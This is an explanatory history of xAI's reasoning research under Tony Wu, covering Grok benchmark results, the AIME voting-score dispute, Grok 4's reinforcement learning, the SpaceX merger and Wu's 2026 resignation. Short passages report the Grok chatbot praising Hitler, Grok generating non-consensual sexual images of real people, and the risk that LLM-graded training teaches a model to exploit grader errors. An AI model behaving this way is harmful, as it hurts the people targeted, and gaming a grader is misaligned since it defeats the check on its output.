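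OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, behaves as though it had learned to backtrack. On a set of hard competition problems, ordinary models wrote solutions about as long as human ones. The o1 models wrote far more and scored higher, and their lead over most of the other models grew with the difficulty of the problem. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* takes this as evidence that o1 searches inside its chain of thought, trying an approach, noticing that it fails and backing up. STaR's reward would have allowed for such a search, since it rewards any solution that reaches the right answer. But a model that produces only its most probable attempt, in the style of ten tidy examples, is unlikely to start backtracking.

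## Reasoning at xAI, from the first Grok to Grok 4, 2023 to 2025

xAI brought out its first reasoning models in February 2025, five months after OpenAI previewed o1. The Groks before that were ordinary language models. Their mathematics scores rose quickly, but xAI published almost nothing about why, and Wu's specialty only becomes visible in the company's announcements with Grok 3 and Grok 4.

All of these models are now obsolete. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the company's release of Grok 4.5 in July 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) covered its successor a month later. The scores below show how the work progressed and how xAI presented it, but they are a poor guide to what Grok can do today.

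### Grok-1 and Grok-1.5

xAI unveiled Grok-1 in November 2023, four months after its public launch, and announced Grok-1.5 at the end of the following March. In the second announcement xAI named coding and mathematics as the areas where the model had improved most, and compared it with several rivals, including these two:

| Test | Grok-1 | Grok-1.5 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
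| MATH | 23.9% | 50.6% | 52.9% | 61% |
| GSM8K | 62.9% | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 63.2% | 74.1% | 67% | 84.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 73% | 81.3% | 86.4% | 86.8% |

The Grok scores on the two mathematics tests are for one answer per problem. On GSM8K, the Grok models were given eight worked examples in the prompt, while Claude 3 Opus was given none and reasoned step by step, so gaps of a few points don't mean much.

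The largest version of Minerva, a 2022 model Wu had helped with, scored 33.6% on MATH with one answer per problem and 50.3% when the most common of many answers was used. Grok-1 was worse than Minerva at school mathematics, while Grok-1.5 roughly matched Minerva's higher score with only one answer per problem.

xAI didn't explain how it doubled the MATH score in under five months. Its announcement describes a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), now 128,000 tokens, and training software that detects faulty machines and drops them from the run. On mathematics it has only the results. Wu's team may have used something like STaR, or the gain may have come from better pre-training data, as Minerva's did. Grok-2 followed in August 2024, also without a thinking mode.

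### Grok 3 learns to think longer

Musk and his researchers presented Grok 3 in a livestream on 17 February 2025. Its Think button switched to a version that xAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason for a few seconds to several minutes. According to xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), this training taught the model to backtrack when it made an error, try other approaches and check its solution. Users could read the reasoning as well as the answer. A smaller model, Grok 3 mini, also had a Think mode.

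xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus, its computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that xAI had built the cluster with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 graphics processors (GPUs), and that the researchers put Grok 3's training at 10 to 15 times the computing power of Grok 2's. That figure doesn't separate pre-training from reinforcement learning. xAI called the scale of its reinforcement learning "unprecedented" but gave no number for it.

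The announcement does include scores with reasoning off and on, which gives some idea of how much the new training was worth.

| Test | Grok 3, off | Grok 3, on | Grok 3 mini, off | Grok 3 mini, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.2% | – | 39.7% | 95.8% |
| AIME 2025 | – | 93.3% | – | – |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.4% | 84.6% | 66.2% | – |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.0% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 80.4% |

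Reasoning nearly doubled the small model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, moving it from more than 15 points behind the large model to slightly ahead. The large model gained 22 points on LiveCodeBench but only 9 on GPQA, which tests science questions. One would expect roughly this pattern from training on checked answers, since a computer can run a program against tests, though GPQA scores also had less room to improve.

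Part of the gain came from extra computation while the models were answering. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, noted in *Grok 3 Scales Up* that the reasoning models used a large but unspecified amount of it. xAI did specify the method behind the 93.3% score on AIME 2025, and that method started an argument.

### The argument over 64 attempts

AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifying round for the US mathematical olympiad. xAI tested Grok 3 on the 2025 exam a week after the exam was released, so the questions were too new to have been in the training data. xAI labelled the 93.3% score "cons@64", short for consensus at 64, which means that the model attempts each question 64 times and only its most common answer counts.

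This is the same voting method that the Minerva team used. It suits AIME well, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and wrong answers have plenty of room to scatter. Suppose a model sits a paper of 15 questions. On twelve of them it gets the right answer in 80% of its attempts, on two in 40%, and on the last one never. Its expected score with one attempt per question is

$$\frac{12 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.4}{15} \approx 69\%$$

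If the model makes 64 attempts and its errors are scattered, the right answer will almost certainly win the vote on fourteen of the fifteen questions. The model then scores 93.3%, the same as Grok 3, without being any better at mathematics than before. The example is invented, and Grok 3's single-attempt score may have been higher or lower than 69%.

xAI's chart set Grok 3's pooled scores beside scores that its rivals had earned with single attempts. OpenAI employees objected. Inside Telecom's *xAI’s Grok 3 Sparks Debate Over AI Benchmarks* reported their complaint that xAI had left out the 64-attempt score of o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model at its highest effort setting. According to LatestLY, an OpenAI employee accused xAI of overselling Grok 3 and said that o3-mini was better. Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, answered that the allegations were "completely wrong" and that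 xAI had "just used the same method you guys used".

His reply is partly fair, since voting is a legitimate way to use a model and xAI disclosed it in the text of its announcement. But OpenAI's employees were objecting to the comparison, and a precedent for reporting voting scores doesn't justify comparing them with a competitor's single-attempt scores. The Minerva paper had listed the two kinds of score in separate columns, and for its largest model they differed by almost 17 points, which could easily reverse the order of two leading models.

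The exam is also short. One paper has only 15 questions, each worth 6.7 points, so a lead that looks comfortable on a chart may come down to one problem. Musk had just told his audience that Grok 3 was "in a league of its own". The dispute undermined the claim that it was ahead of OpenAI's best at reasoning, though it did not show that Grok 3 was a weak model.

### Grok 4: reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training

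xAI announced Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Wu explained the training at the launch. As Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, reported, he told viewers that between Grok 3 and Grok 4 the company was "putting a lot of compute into reasoning and RL" (reinforcement learning).

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) gives the most detail the company published about this work. During the work on Grok 3's reasoning, the researchers had noticed that results kept improving as they added reinforcement learning, and they concluded that they could add far more. For Grok 4 they ran it on Colossus, which by then had 200,000 GPUs, "at pretraining scale". The run used over ten times as much computing power as any before it. New infrastructure and algorithms made the training six times as efficient, though it isn't clear whether the tenfold figure already takes that into account.

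Earlier reinforcement learning had relied mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. For Grok 4, xAI collected verifiable problems in "many more domains". This may well have been the hardest part, because a cluster ten times larger helps little if the reasoning team runs out of problems at the edge of the model's ability or its checkers accept bad answers. xAI didn't name the new domains or explain how it checked answers in them. DeepLearning.AI noted in *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* that the company had not published a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training, testing and risks.

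Musk claimed at the launch that Grok 4 had received "100 times more training than Grok 2", with one tenfold increase for Grok 3 and another for Grok 4. Going by xAI's other figures, the second increase makes sense only for reinforcement learning, not for total training. An opening slide showed equal pre-training for Grok 3 and Grok 4. If Grok 4's reinforcement learning was about as large as its pre-training, its total was about 2 times the pre-training amount. Grok 3's reinforcement learning was at most a tenth of Grok 4's, so its total was about 1.1 times the pre-training amount. Total training therefore less than doubled between the two models, and Grok 4 received something like 18 to 27 times as much as Grok 2.

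Reinforcement learning went from less than a tenth of the computing power xAI used for training to about half. Ba told the same audience that xAI had used ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as rivals had for any of their models. Rivals don't publish that number, so this was at best an informed guess.

#### Searching as part of reasoning

xAI also used reinforcement learning to teach Grok 4 to use tools, including a code interpreter, a web browser and a search engine for posts on X. In the usual version of such training, the model can interrupt its chain of thought to write a search query or a short program. The system runs it and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there. When the final answer passes the check, training makes the whole series of choices more probable, including the decision to search and the wording of the query. Nobody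 has to write examples of good searches.

In xAI's demonstration, a user vaguely remembers a popular post about a crazy word puzzle that had something to do with legs. Grok 4 first searches X for viral posts about it in early July. The results mention words that end in sounds like "toe", "calf", "knee" and "shin", and link them to puzzle 756 of Connections, a *New York Times* word game. Grok 4 looks up that puzzle's answers on the web, then runs several narrower searches on X, the last limited to posts with at least 500 likes. After a minute, it describes the puzzle and names a post.

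The example shows Grok 4's persistence and why this kind of task is hard to train on. In its reasoning, Grok 4 identifies a post with 89,123 likes as the likely match, but the post in its answer has a little over 21,000. Perhaps the first post quoted the second, but a reader can't tell from the displayed reasoning, and only the user could say whether the answer was the right post. A program can check that 47 + 38 is 85 far more easily than it can check whether Grok 4 found the post the user meant.

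#### Grok 4 Heavy

Grok 4 Heavy runs several copies of the model on the same problem at once. xAI called this parallel test-time compute, and its illustration shows three agents working for ten minutes. Access cost $300 a month, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

Voting over 64 attempts also uses parallel computation, but Musk described Heavy's agents as more like a study group that compares its work before settling on an answer. Comparing work could make a large difference on hard problems. Minerva often reached the right answer in at least one attempt but lost it in the vote. If only one of Heavy's agents finds the key step, a vote will probably reject its answer too. Agents that read each other's solutions might recognise the right one, though they may also be persuaded by a wrong one.

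#### What the tests measured

These are the main scores that xAI reported for Grok 4, with the conditions of each test.

| Test | Model and conditions | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, all questions | Grok 4, no tools | 25.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 21.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all questions | Grok 4, with tools | 38.6% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 26.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all questions | Grok 4 Heavy, with tools | 44.4% | – |
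| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only questions | Grok 4 Heavy, with Python and internet | 50.7% | – |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | Grok 4 Heavy | 61.9% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | Grok 4 | 15.9% | Claude Opus 4: about 8.6% |
| Vending-Bench (running a simulated business) | Grok 4, average of five runs | $4,694 | Claude Opus 4: $2,077; humans: $844 |

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of about 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many fields. Wu presented Grok 4's result at the launch and stressed that earlier models had scored in single digits. The headline score of 50.7% depended on using tools and several agents and leaving out the questions with images. Without those advantages, Grok 4 got about a quarter of the exam right, four points ahead of Google's model. The result is also harder to interpret because the exam's questions are public, and a model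 with internet access might come across the answers.

The ARC-AGI-2 score has the best support. In Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, Greg Kamradt says his organisation, which runs the test, approved the results slide xAI showed at the launch. The article also quotes Alex Olteanu, an editor at the education platform DataCamp, who tested Grok 4. Its chains of thought and mathematics impressed him, but he thought it might struggle with large code bases.

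Musk went well beyond these results when he said that Grok 4 was "better than Ph.D. level in every subject, no exceptions". None of the tests in the table covered how the model would behave in public. The day before the launch, the Grok chatbot on X had praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Reinforcement learning on checked answers does not directly prevent such behavior, because the answers are checked only for correctness.

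### Smaller and more agreeable models

xAI's later releases in 2025 mostly made Grok 4's reasoning cheaper or applied its training methods to other things. At the July launch the company had promised a specialised coding model within weeks, and Grok Code Fast 1 came out in late August. Grok 4 Fast followed in September. It combined the reasoning and non-reasoning modes in one set of weights, and by xAI's account it used 40% fewer thinking tokens than Grok 4 on average for similar results.

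Grok 4.1, released in November, was a bigger departure. xAI used the reinforcement learning system it had built for Grok 4 to improve the model's style, personality and helpfulness. No program can check whether a reply is tactful, so the company had its own reasoning models grade the replies. This was a step toward the plan it had described in July, to move beyond verifiable rewards to messier real-world problems. It also gave up the main protection of Wu's early methods. A grader that is itself a language model can be wrong in consistent ways, and training will then teach the new model to produce replies that the grader wrongly scores highly.

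### What Wu did, and what he can't take credit for

According to a footnote in the STaR paper, Wu and Zelikman contributed equally. There is no equally precise record of Wu's work on Grok. xAI did not list authors on its announcements, so the evidence for his part comes from his appearance at the Grok 4 launch and from journalists.

The sources agree that Wu led the reasoning work. Fortune (2026) described him as the leader of the reasoning team and Ba as the head of research and safety. Wayt, in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover*, wrote of "teams" in the plural. Musk promoted Wu in 2025, along with Guodong Zhang, who would later take over Wu's teams, according to an organisation chart of xAI that The Information last updated on 23 November of that year. The chart named both men among the company's most important figures. This fits The Decoder's report that Wu answered directly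 to Musk.

The Decoder's other claim, that Wu was also in charge of foundation models, is less certain. Neither Fortune nor Wayt described his job so broadly, and the wider role would have overlapped with Ba's responsibility for research. At the launch, Wu spoke about reasoning and reinforcement learning. He may have gained the wider role with his promotion, or the two descriptions may have come to mean nearly the same thing, because once reinforcement learning took up half of Grok 4's training, whoever ran reasoning was responsible for much of the foundation model. Wu most likely led reasoning throughout the period for which there is evidence, and by late 2025 he probably had a say in other work too.

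His strong colleagues included Zelikman, the first author of STaR, who worked on Grok until September 2025, so for a time xAI employed both of the paper's lead contributors. Grok's reasoning training resembles STaR in that both reward a model for attempts that reach a correct answer. But this overlap doesn't establish that Grok's reasoning was STaR on a larger scale, because by 2025 every leading developer was using some version of the method, and xAI could already see from OpenAI's o1 that it worked.

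Grok 4 stood out largely because of the computing power behind it. Colossus came online in September 2024 with 100,000 GPUs and passed 200,000 the following May, according to SiliconANGLE's (2025) report on the Grok 4 launch. Musk's ability to raise money and build quickly made that possible. A reasoning team elsewhere with the same ideas and a tenth of the chips could not have run the same experiment. Wu's team still had to make the training work at that size, and the sixfold gain in efficiency, if accurate, was a substantial technical achievement. But xAI credited the gain to new infrastructure as well as algorithms, so engineers outside the reasoning team probably contributed to it.

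Some of Grok's ability came from OpenAI's models. On 30 April 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, Musk admitted that xAI had to some extent "distilled" those models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). Distillation means training one model on text generated by another. Bernama's *Musk Says OpenAI 'partially' Used To Train X-AI Models* (2026) quotes him as saying "partially". Musk also argued that AI companies generally do this to each other, and Semafor agrees that the practice is common, though increasingly less accepted.

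The admission makes it harder to say how much of Grok's reasoning xAI's own methods produced. A model can learn to solve problems by trial and error, as in STaR, or by imitating the solutions of a model that can already solve them, and it could get the same benchmark score either way. "Partially" could mean a few thousand examples or a large part of the post-training data, and the admission leaves unclear which version of Grok was involved. OpenAI hid its reasoning models' full chains of thought and showed users only summaries, so xAI could not have copied the full chains directly. It could have copied the finished solutions, which would have given Grok a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

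## The months before the resignation, autumn 2025 to early February 2026

On 23 November 2025, The Information listed Wu among xAI's most important figures. Business Insider reported that a few weeks before Wu resigned, Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who ran pre-training, took over post-training and some of the teams that reported to Wu.

The change may have been a demotion, but there was also a practical reason for it. Pre-training and reinforcement learning competed for the same chips, and putting one person in charge of both meant that someone below Musk could decide how to divide them. xAI might well have taken teams from Wu for that reason without having any complaint about him, though it could have put both stages under him and chose Zhang instead.

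Just after Wu and Ba announced their exits, Theo Wayt of The Information wrote in a column that when Musk focuses on a problem, he usually either fires people or makes them so miserable that they quit, and that this seemed to have happened again. Wayt inferred this from Musk's habits as a boss, which are weaker evidence than an insider's account of how Musk regarded Wu. Wayt also described Wu as the leader of the reasoning teams, so Wu apparently still had a substantial job when he left.

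### Late models and a scandal

Wayt had better evidence about Grok. In the first week of February he had reported that Musk was dissatisfied with xAI's progress on it. The company's last main release had been Grok 4.1, in November. According to the newsletter Natural 20, the next flagship, Grok 4.20, was still in beta in March, and a newly hired researcher would probably work on Grok 5. Grok 4.20 is therefore the most likely cause of Musk's dissatisfaction that winter, though he may have been unhappy about Grok 5 too.

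Musk caused some of the delays himself. According to Outlook Respawn, a gaming site citing Business Insider, he held back one release because he was dissatisfied with how the model did when he tested it on Baldur's Gate, a series of role-playing video games. He pulled engineers off other projects to improve Grok's knowledge of games. He had also held back Grok 3.5, which xAI had planned for around May 2025, because he judged it "still too rough around the edges".

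Three people familiar with the matter told Business Insider that by the end of 2025 xAI was running at least five "war rooms" at once, each for a different technical priority. One was solely for training Grok to reach Challenger, the highest competitive rank in the online battle game League of Legends. With that many running together, it is hard to see how any of them could have been given people or chips ahead of the others.

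The two gaming projects pose different problems for a reasoning team. League of Legends suits reinforcement learning because every match has a winner, so results can be scored automatically. Wu had done this kind of work at DeepMind on StarCraft II, although there is no evidence that he took part in xAI's project. Advice about a story-driven game like Baldur's Gate can't be scored this way. If the test is whether Musk likes the answers, the team gets only a handful of judgments, late in the process, while training would need many thousands. Even after fixing the answers he complained about, the team can't easily tell whether he will like the next ones.

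The pace was hard on people elsewhere in the company too. Mike Liberatore, the chief financial officer, had left for OpenAI after 102 days of what he called "120+ hour weeks", according to *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder*. Greg Yang, another co-founder, stepped back in January because of chronic Lyme disease.

That winter xAI also faced a scandal because Grok had generated sexual images of real people without their consent. In mid-January, the Chinese technology site DoNews reported that X had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing ones, tightened its limits on images of minors and reserved image generation for paying users. The scandal continued despite these restrictions, and Business Insider's *Elon Musk's xAI loses another cofounder* lists a French raid among its consequences. The scandal has no known connection to Wu's resignation, but it added to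 xAI's difficulties just before the merger. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) lists growing attention from regulators among those difficulties, along with well-funded rivals and billions of dollars of debt.

### What xAI cost to run

Outsiders got a detailed look at xAI's finances only after Wu had gone, when SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the prospectus it had to give investors, divides the business into three segments. The AI segment combines xAI with X, which xAI had bought in March 2025. These are the figures for 2025, in billions of dollars:

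| Segment | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (xAI and X) | 3.2 | −6.4 | −1.2 | 12.7 |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink satellite internet) | 11.4 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Space (rockets and spacecraft) | 4.1 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |

The AI segment's operating loss was about four times its 2024 loss of $1.6 billion. SpaceX mainly blames higher costs for cloud computing, facilities and employees. Research and development spending rose from $1.2 billion to $5.1 billion as the company hurried to add computing power for Grok. Some of that surely paid for the kind of work Wu led, such as Grok 4's reinforcement learning.

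The operating loss understates how much money xAI needed, because accountants spread the cost of a data center over several years while the company needs the cash up front. Adjusted EBITDA roughly measures the cash a business produces before such purchases. It starts from the operating result and adds back depreciation and amortization, pay in shares, restructuring charges and write-downs. Subtracting capital spending from it gives a crude measure of how much outside money the business needs. For the AI segment in 2025, that was about $14 billion, before any interest on its debt.

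Sales were far too low to cover this. The AI segment brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, that was about a third less than Twitter alone had brought in during the quarter before Musk took it over. Grok's revenue had therefore not made up for what X had lost.

xAI depended on investors and lenders, including Musk's other companies. On 28 January 2026, Tesla disclosed that it had invested $2 billion in xAI (Electrek, 2026). At the average rate of 2025, that would have covered the AI segment's needs for about seven weeks. The segment's capital spending then rose to $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, and at that pace $2 billion would have lasted about three weeks.

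### SpaceX buys xAI

On 2 February, five days after Tesla's disclosure, Musk announced that SpaceX had acquired xAI. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. It made xAI, which Wu had helped start as a small laboratory, a division of a company that earned most of its money from satellite internet.

The $250 billion price looks generous to xAI. It was about 78 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue, while SpaceX's $1 trillion valuation was about 65 times the revenue of its other two segments. Without xAI, the combined company would have had an operating profit of about $3.8 billion in 2025 instead of a loss of $2.6 billion. Investors pay more for companies they expect to grow quickly, so this doesn't prove that the price was wrong. But Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, which the prospectus describes as "entities under common control", so the price is weaker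 evidence of xAI's worth than one negotiated by two independent companies.

#### The case for data centers in space

Musk said the deal's purpose was to build "orbital data centers", satellites that carry AI chips and run on sunlight. According to Fortune (2026), he has called them the most cost-effective way to produce computing power for AI. He also wrote of eventually "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe".

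The prospectus sets out a more sober version of the argument. AI needs increasing amounts of electricity, but US generation grew by only 0.1% a year between 2008 and 2023, and by less than 3% a year over the next two years. A solar panel in the right orbit gets almost constant sunlight with no atmosphere in the way, so it can produce more than five times as much energy as one of the same size on the ground. SpaceX can mass-produce satellites and launch them on its own rockets. Starlink would carry questions up to the chips and answers back down. The company says it might deploy millions of these satellites, and hopes to start as early as 2028.

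Whether computing is cheaper in orbit depends on the cost of launching the panels, chips and cooling equipment, as well as on the energy each panel produces. The plan relies on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, which was still in test flights when the company filed the prospectus. SpaceX wants to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99%, from a historical average of $18,500 a kilogram to $185 or less. The first version of its Falcon 9 rocket, in 2010, cut the cost to about $2,700, so Starship would have to be nearly fifteen times cheaper. The chips would also have to survive radiation, and nobody could easily repair them. SpaceX warns investors that its plans for orbital computing may never be commercially viable and require far more AI chips than it can currently get.

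#### The case that it was a rescue

Peers (2026), in *The Briefing*, an evening column for The Information, had "no question" that Musk's motive was financial. His best argument is about timing. SpaceX was already planning a stock market listing, and investors already expected its pitch to include data centers in space, so it was unclear why SpaceX would take on xAI's losses at that point if the satellites were years away. Peers also pointed out that Musk did not try to explain in his statement how xAI would help SpaceX put data centers into orbit.

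One possible reason for the merger is that xAI would be a guaranteed customer for SpaceX's satellites, but a supplier of computing power doesn't need to own its customers. The day before the merger, Oracle had announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion for new data centers, presumably on the ground, to serve customers including xAI and OpenAI. xAI could have rented space on SpaceX's satellites in the same way, if they were ever built.

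Money explains the timing much better. xAI needed billions of dollars every quarter, and its largest competitors could pay for their AI research out of advertising profits. As part of SpaceX, it could share in whatever the listing raised. Peers also argued that SpaceX's own earnings would not be enough, and the prospectus later supported his argument. In 2025 Starlink had about $3 billion left after capital spending, but the rocket business used slightly more than that. By this measure, SpaceX without xAI was roughly breaking even and had no spare money to fund Grok.

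The attraction must have been the listing, from which SpaceX expected to raise about $74 billion. The prospectus puts AI computing infrastructure first among the planned uses for the money. At its early 2026 rate of spending, the AI segment would use up the full amount in a little over two years, even if rockets and Starlink needed none of it.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) took a more hopeful view, presenting the deal as an attempt to "supercharge" xAI with help from one of Musk's most successful companies. The deal could still be a rescue, because a laboratory that is short of money becomes a more serious competitor when it gets some. "Rescue" may be too strong a word, though, if it implies that xAI was about to fail. xAI had just received $2 billion, but the money came from another company that Musk runs, so it is weak evidence of whether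 independent investors would have kept funding xAI. Musk may sincerely believe in data centers in orbit, but SpaceX could have pursued them without buying xAI, and xAI had to pay for its data centers on Earth before 2028.

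## The resignation of 9 February 2026 and the explanations for it

Wu gave no reason for resigning, and Musk did not name him when he wrote about the departures two days later. Reporters and former employees have suggested several explanations: Wu had something new in mind, Musk pushed him out, the merger meant he could afford to leave, the work had worn people down, or xAI had stopped caring about safety. More than one of these could be true, but most of the evidence concerns Ba or the staff in general rather than Wu.

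### From Monday night to Wednesday

Some reports date Wu's post to 9 February and others to the 10th. According to *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder*, he posted it late on Monday the 9th. Theo Wayt of The Information wrote that he posted it early on Tuesday. Both are right if Wu posted after 9 p.m. in California, when it was past midnight in New York. It was already Tuesday in Europe and Asia.

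In his short post, Wu wrote that it was "time for my next chapter" and thanked Musk for believing in the mission. He said he would miss the people, the "warrooms" and the battles they had fought together. He probably meant "warrooms" literally, since xAI ran war rooms. He wrote that "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains and redefine what's possible". He did not mention the merger, Grok or the teams he had led.

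Ba followed late on Tuesday. He called it his "last day at xAI", thanked Musk and, as Nolan reported, promised to stay close to the team as a friend. He came closest to giving a reason when he said it was time to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", presumably borrowing "gradient" from model training to say that he wanted to reconsider his direction. He also predicted that self-improving AI could arrive within a year, according to The Decoder.

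One copy of Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk’s xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) is timestamped 8:26 p.m. on Tuesday, so the two posts were less than a day apart. Reuters noted that neither man explained why he was resigning or gave details of what he would do next.

Musk also spoke to his staff that week, but the sources differ on when. Field (2026), in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, places an internal meeting on Tuesday, at which Musk reportedly talked about building a satellite factory and a city on the Moon. Oreskovic (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that Musk told staff on Wednesday about a reorganization into four groups. Musk published a recording of a 45-minute staff meeting that covered the reorganization. Most likely, he held one meeting on Tuesday and outsiders learned its contents on Wednesday, but there may have been two meetings. It is also unclear whether Ba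 posted before or after Musk spoke.

On Wednesday, 11 February, Musk wrote on X that he had reorganized xAI to "improve speed of execution" and that this "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". He also said that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. Curry (2026) noted in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* that Musk did not say whether the departures were voluntary.

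#### How many founders had left

Nolan gives the dates of the earlier exits and some of the reasons.

| Order | Founder | Left | Reason or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI |
| 2 | Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | – |
| 3 | Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
| 4 | Greg Yang | January 2026 | Health |
| 5 | Tony Wu | 9 February 2026 | None given |
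| 6 | Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | None given |

Wu was the fifth founder to leave and the fourth within about a year. Ba's exit brought the total to six of the twelve, leaving Musk with five co-founders. Nolan and Curry both count five exits in the preceding year. That is correct if the five are Szegedy, Babuschkin, Yang, Wu and Ba, but Nolan lists Kosic among them, and he had left about a year and a half earlier.

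Using public posts, Nolan counted at least six researchers besides the founders who had left xAI in the previous few weeks, including Hang Gao, a member of the technical staff. Over the preceding year, xAI had also lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering. Nolan acknowledged that AI researchers change jobs often but considered the scale of the exits at xAI unusual.

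### Did Wu want to build something new?

The best evidence for this explanation is Wu's own remark that a small team with good AI could do remarkable things. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica suggested in *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder* that the remark could hint at Wu's motive, and compared the small team with xAI's reported 1,200 employees in March 2025. xAI had twelve people when Wu started and was a division of SpaceX when he left, so he might well have wanted to test his idea somewhere smaller.

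His research interests also fit this explanation. He had joined xAI hoping to work on hard mathematics, and by the end of 2025 one of its war rooms was training Grok to play League of Legends. A researcher with his interests could easily have become restless, although his farewell didn't mention mathematics.

Some of his colleagues did leave to start companies. Field quotes a former employee, Vahid Kazemi, who said he was starting something new because all AI labs were building "the exact same thing" and he found that boring. Another left to work on speeding up science. A third launched Nuraline, an AI infrastructure company, with other people from xAI. Babuschkin had already gone into venture capital. Founding something was a common next step for people leaving xAI, which makes it more likely that Wu planned to do the same.

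Even so, his post is weak evidence of a plan. He made the remark about the era in general and did not say that the small team would be his. The idea was also fairly standard at xAI, whose Macrohard project aimed to have AI agents do the work of whole companies, so believing it was no reason to leave. People also tend to sound excited about the future in a farewell whatever the circumstances, and Wu could have published the same words if Musk had dismissed him. A "next chapter" could equally have meant a job at another laboratory, and Curry noted that it was unclear whether a competitor had poached either man.

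### Did Musk push him out?

Musk's post of 11 February is the obvious evidence for this, since he came close to saying that he had let people go. His remark about people who suit a company's early stages also seems to describe founders better than anyone else. But he didn't name Wu in either statement, and at least eight people had left in the preceding weeks, so "some people" could mean any of them.

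Musk also had a reason to present the departures this way. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan wrote that a continuing wave of exits could "spook potential investors". Investors would probably worry less if Musk was replacing people to speed things up than if his best researchers were quitting. Musk's account may still be true, but he would have had the same incentive to give it if everyone had left by choice.

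Better evidence comes from a few weeks before the resignation, when Guodong Zhang took over some of the teams that reported to Wu. Musk was also dissatisfied with Grok's progress, and a model's weaknesses in reasoning would reflect on the person in charge of reasoning. Wayt thought that Musk had driven both men out, and correctly expected more senior people to follow. Zhang announced his exit on 12 March, as Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported.

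The new structure adds a little to the case. Musk arranged xAI around four products: Grok, image and video generation, coding, and Macrohard. None of these is a reasoning group. People still had to work on reasoning, but if Musk had settled on this structure before 9 February, Wu may have known that his job leading reasoning as a separate field was about to disappear. Musk may instead have drawn up or changed the structure because Wu and Ba were leaving.

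"Pushed out" could mean that Musk dismissed Wu or that he took away enough of Wu's job to make him want to go. The evidence for a dismissal is thin. Wu apparently still led reasoning teams when he left, and nobody has published an account of Musk telling him to leave. It is much more plausible that Wu's job had become smaller and less attractive. That would fit the transfer of teams and explain why he thanked Musk so warmly, though shareholders have good reason to be polite about a company's chief executive anyway.

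### Did the merger free him to leave?

Shares in a private company can be valuable but hard to sell. The merger made it easier for xAI's staff to sell theirs. Field wrote at the time that employees with shares now seemed to have more money to fund their own ideas, and that a merger is often a natural time to leave.

*Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says* (Wang, 2026) first reported the terms on the day of the merger. Holders would get 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, and some executives could take $75.46 in cash instead. The Decoder described the cash offer more broadly, citing an email to employees that the Wall Street Journal had obtained. SpaceX later confirmed both figures in its filing, which says the cash was available to any "eligible service provider" who held certain classes of xAI stock. Wu would presumably have qualified, as a founder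 who still worked at xAI on 2 February.

The two options were worth the same on the day. The cash price implies a value for one SpaceX share of

$$\frac{\$75.46}{0.1433} \approx \$527$$

which matches the price in The Decoder's report. The figure of $75.46 was also what investors had paid for a share in xAI's Series E, its latest funding round in the filing's list. xAI's employees could therefore sell at the same price as the newest outside investors had paid, without having to find a buyer.

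In May SpaceX split each of its shares into five, so one old xAI share became 0.7165 of a new SpaceX share. Michigan Public (2026) reported that SpaceX sold its shares to the public at $135 in June and that they closed at $160.95 on the first day of trading, 12 June. This is what one old xAI share was worth under each option:

| Option | Value of one old xAI share |
|---|---|
| Cash at the merger | $75.46 |
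| SpaceX stock at the June offer price | $96.73 |
| SpaceX stock at the first-day close | $115.32 |

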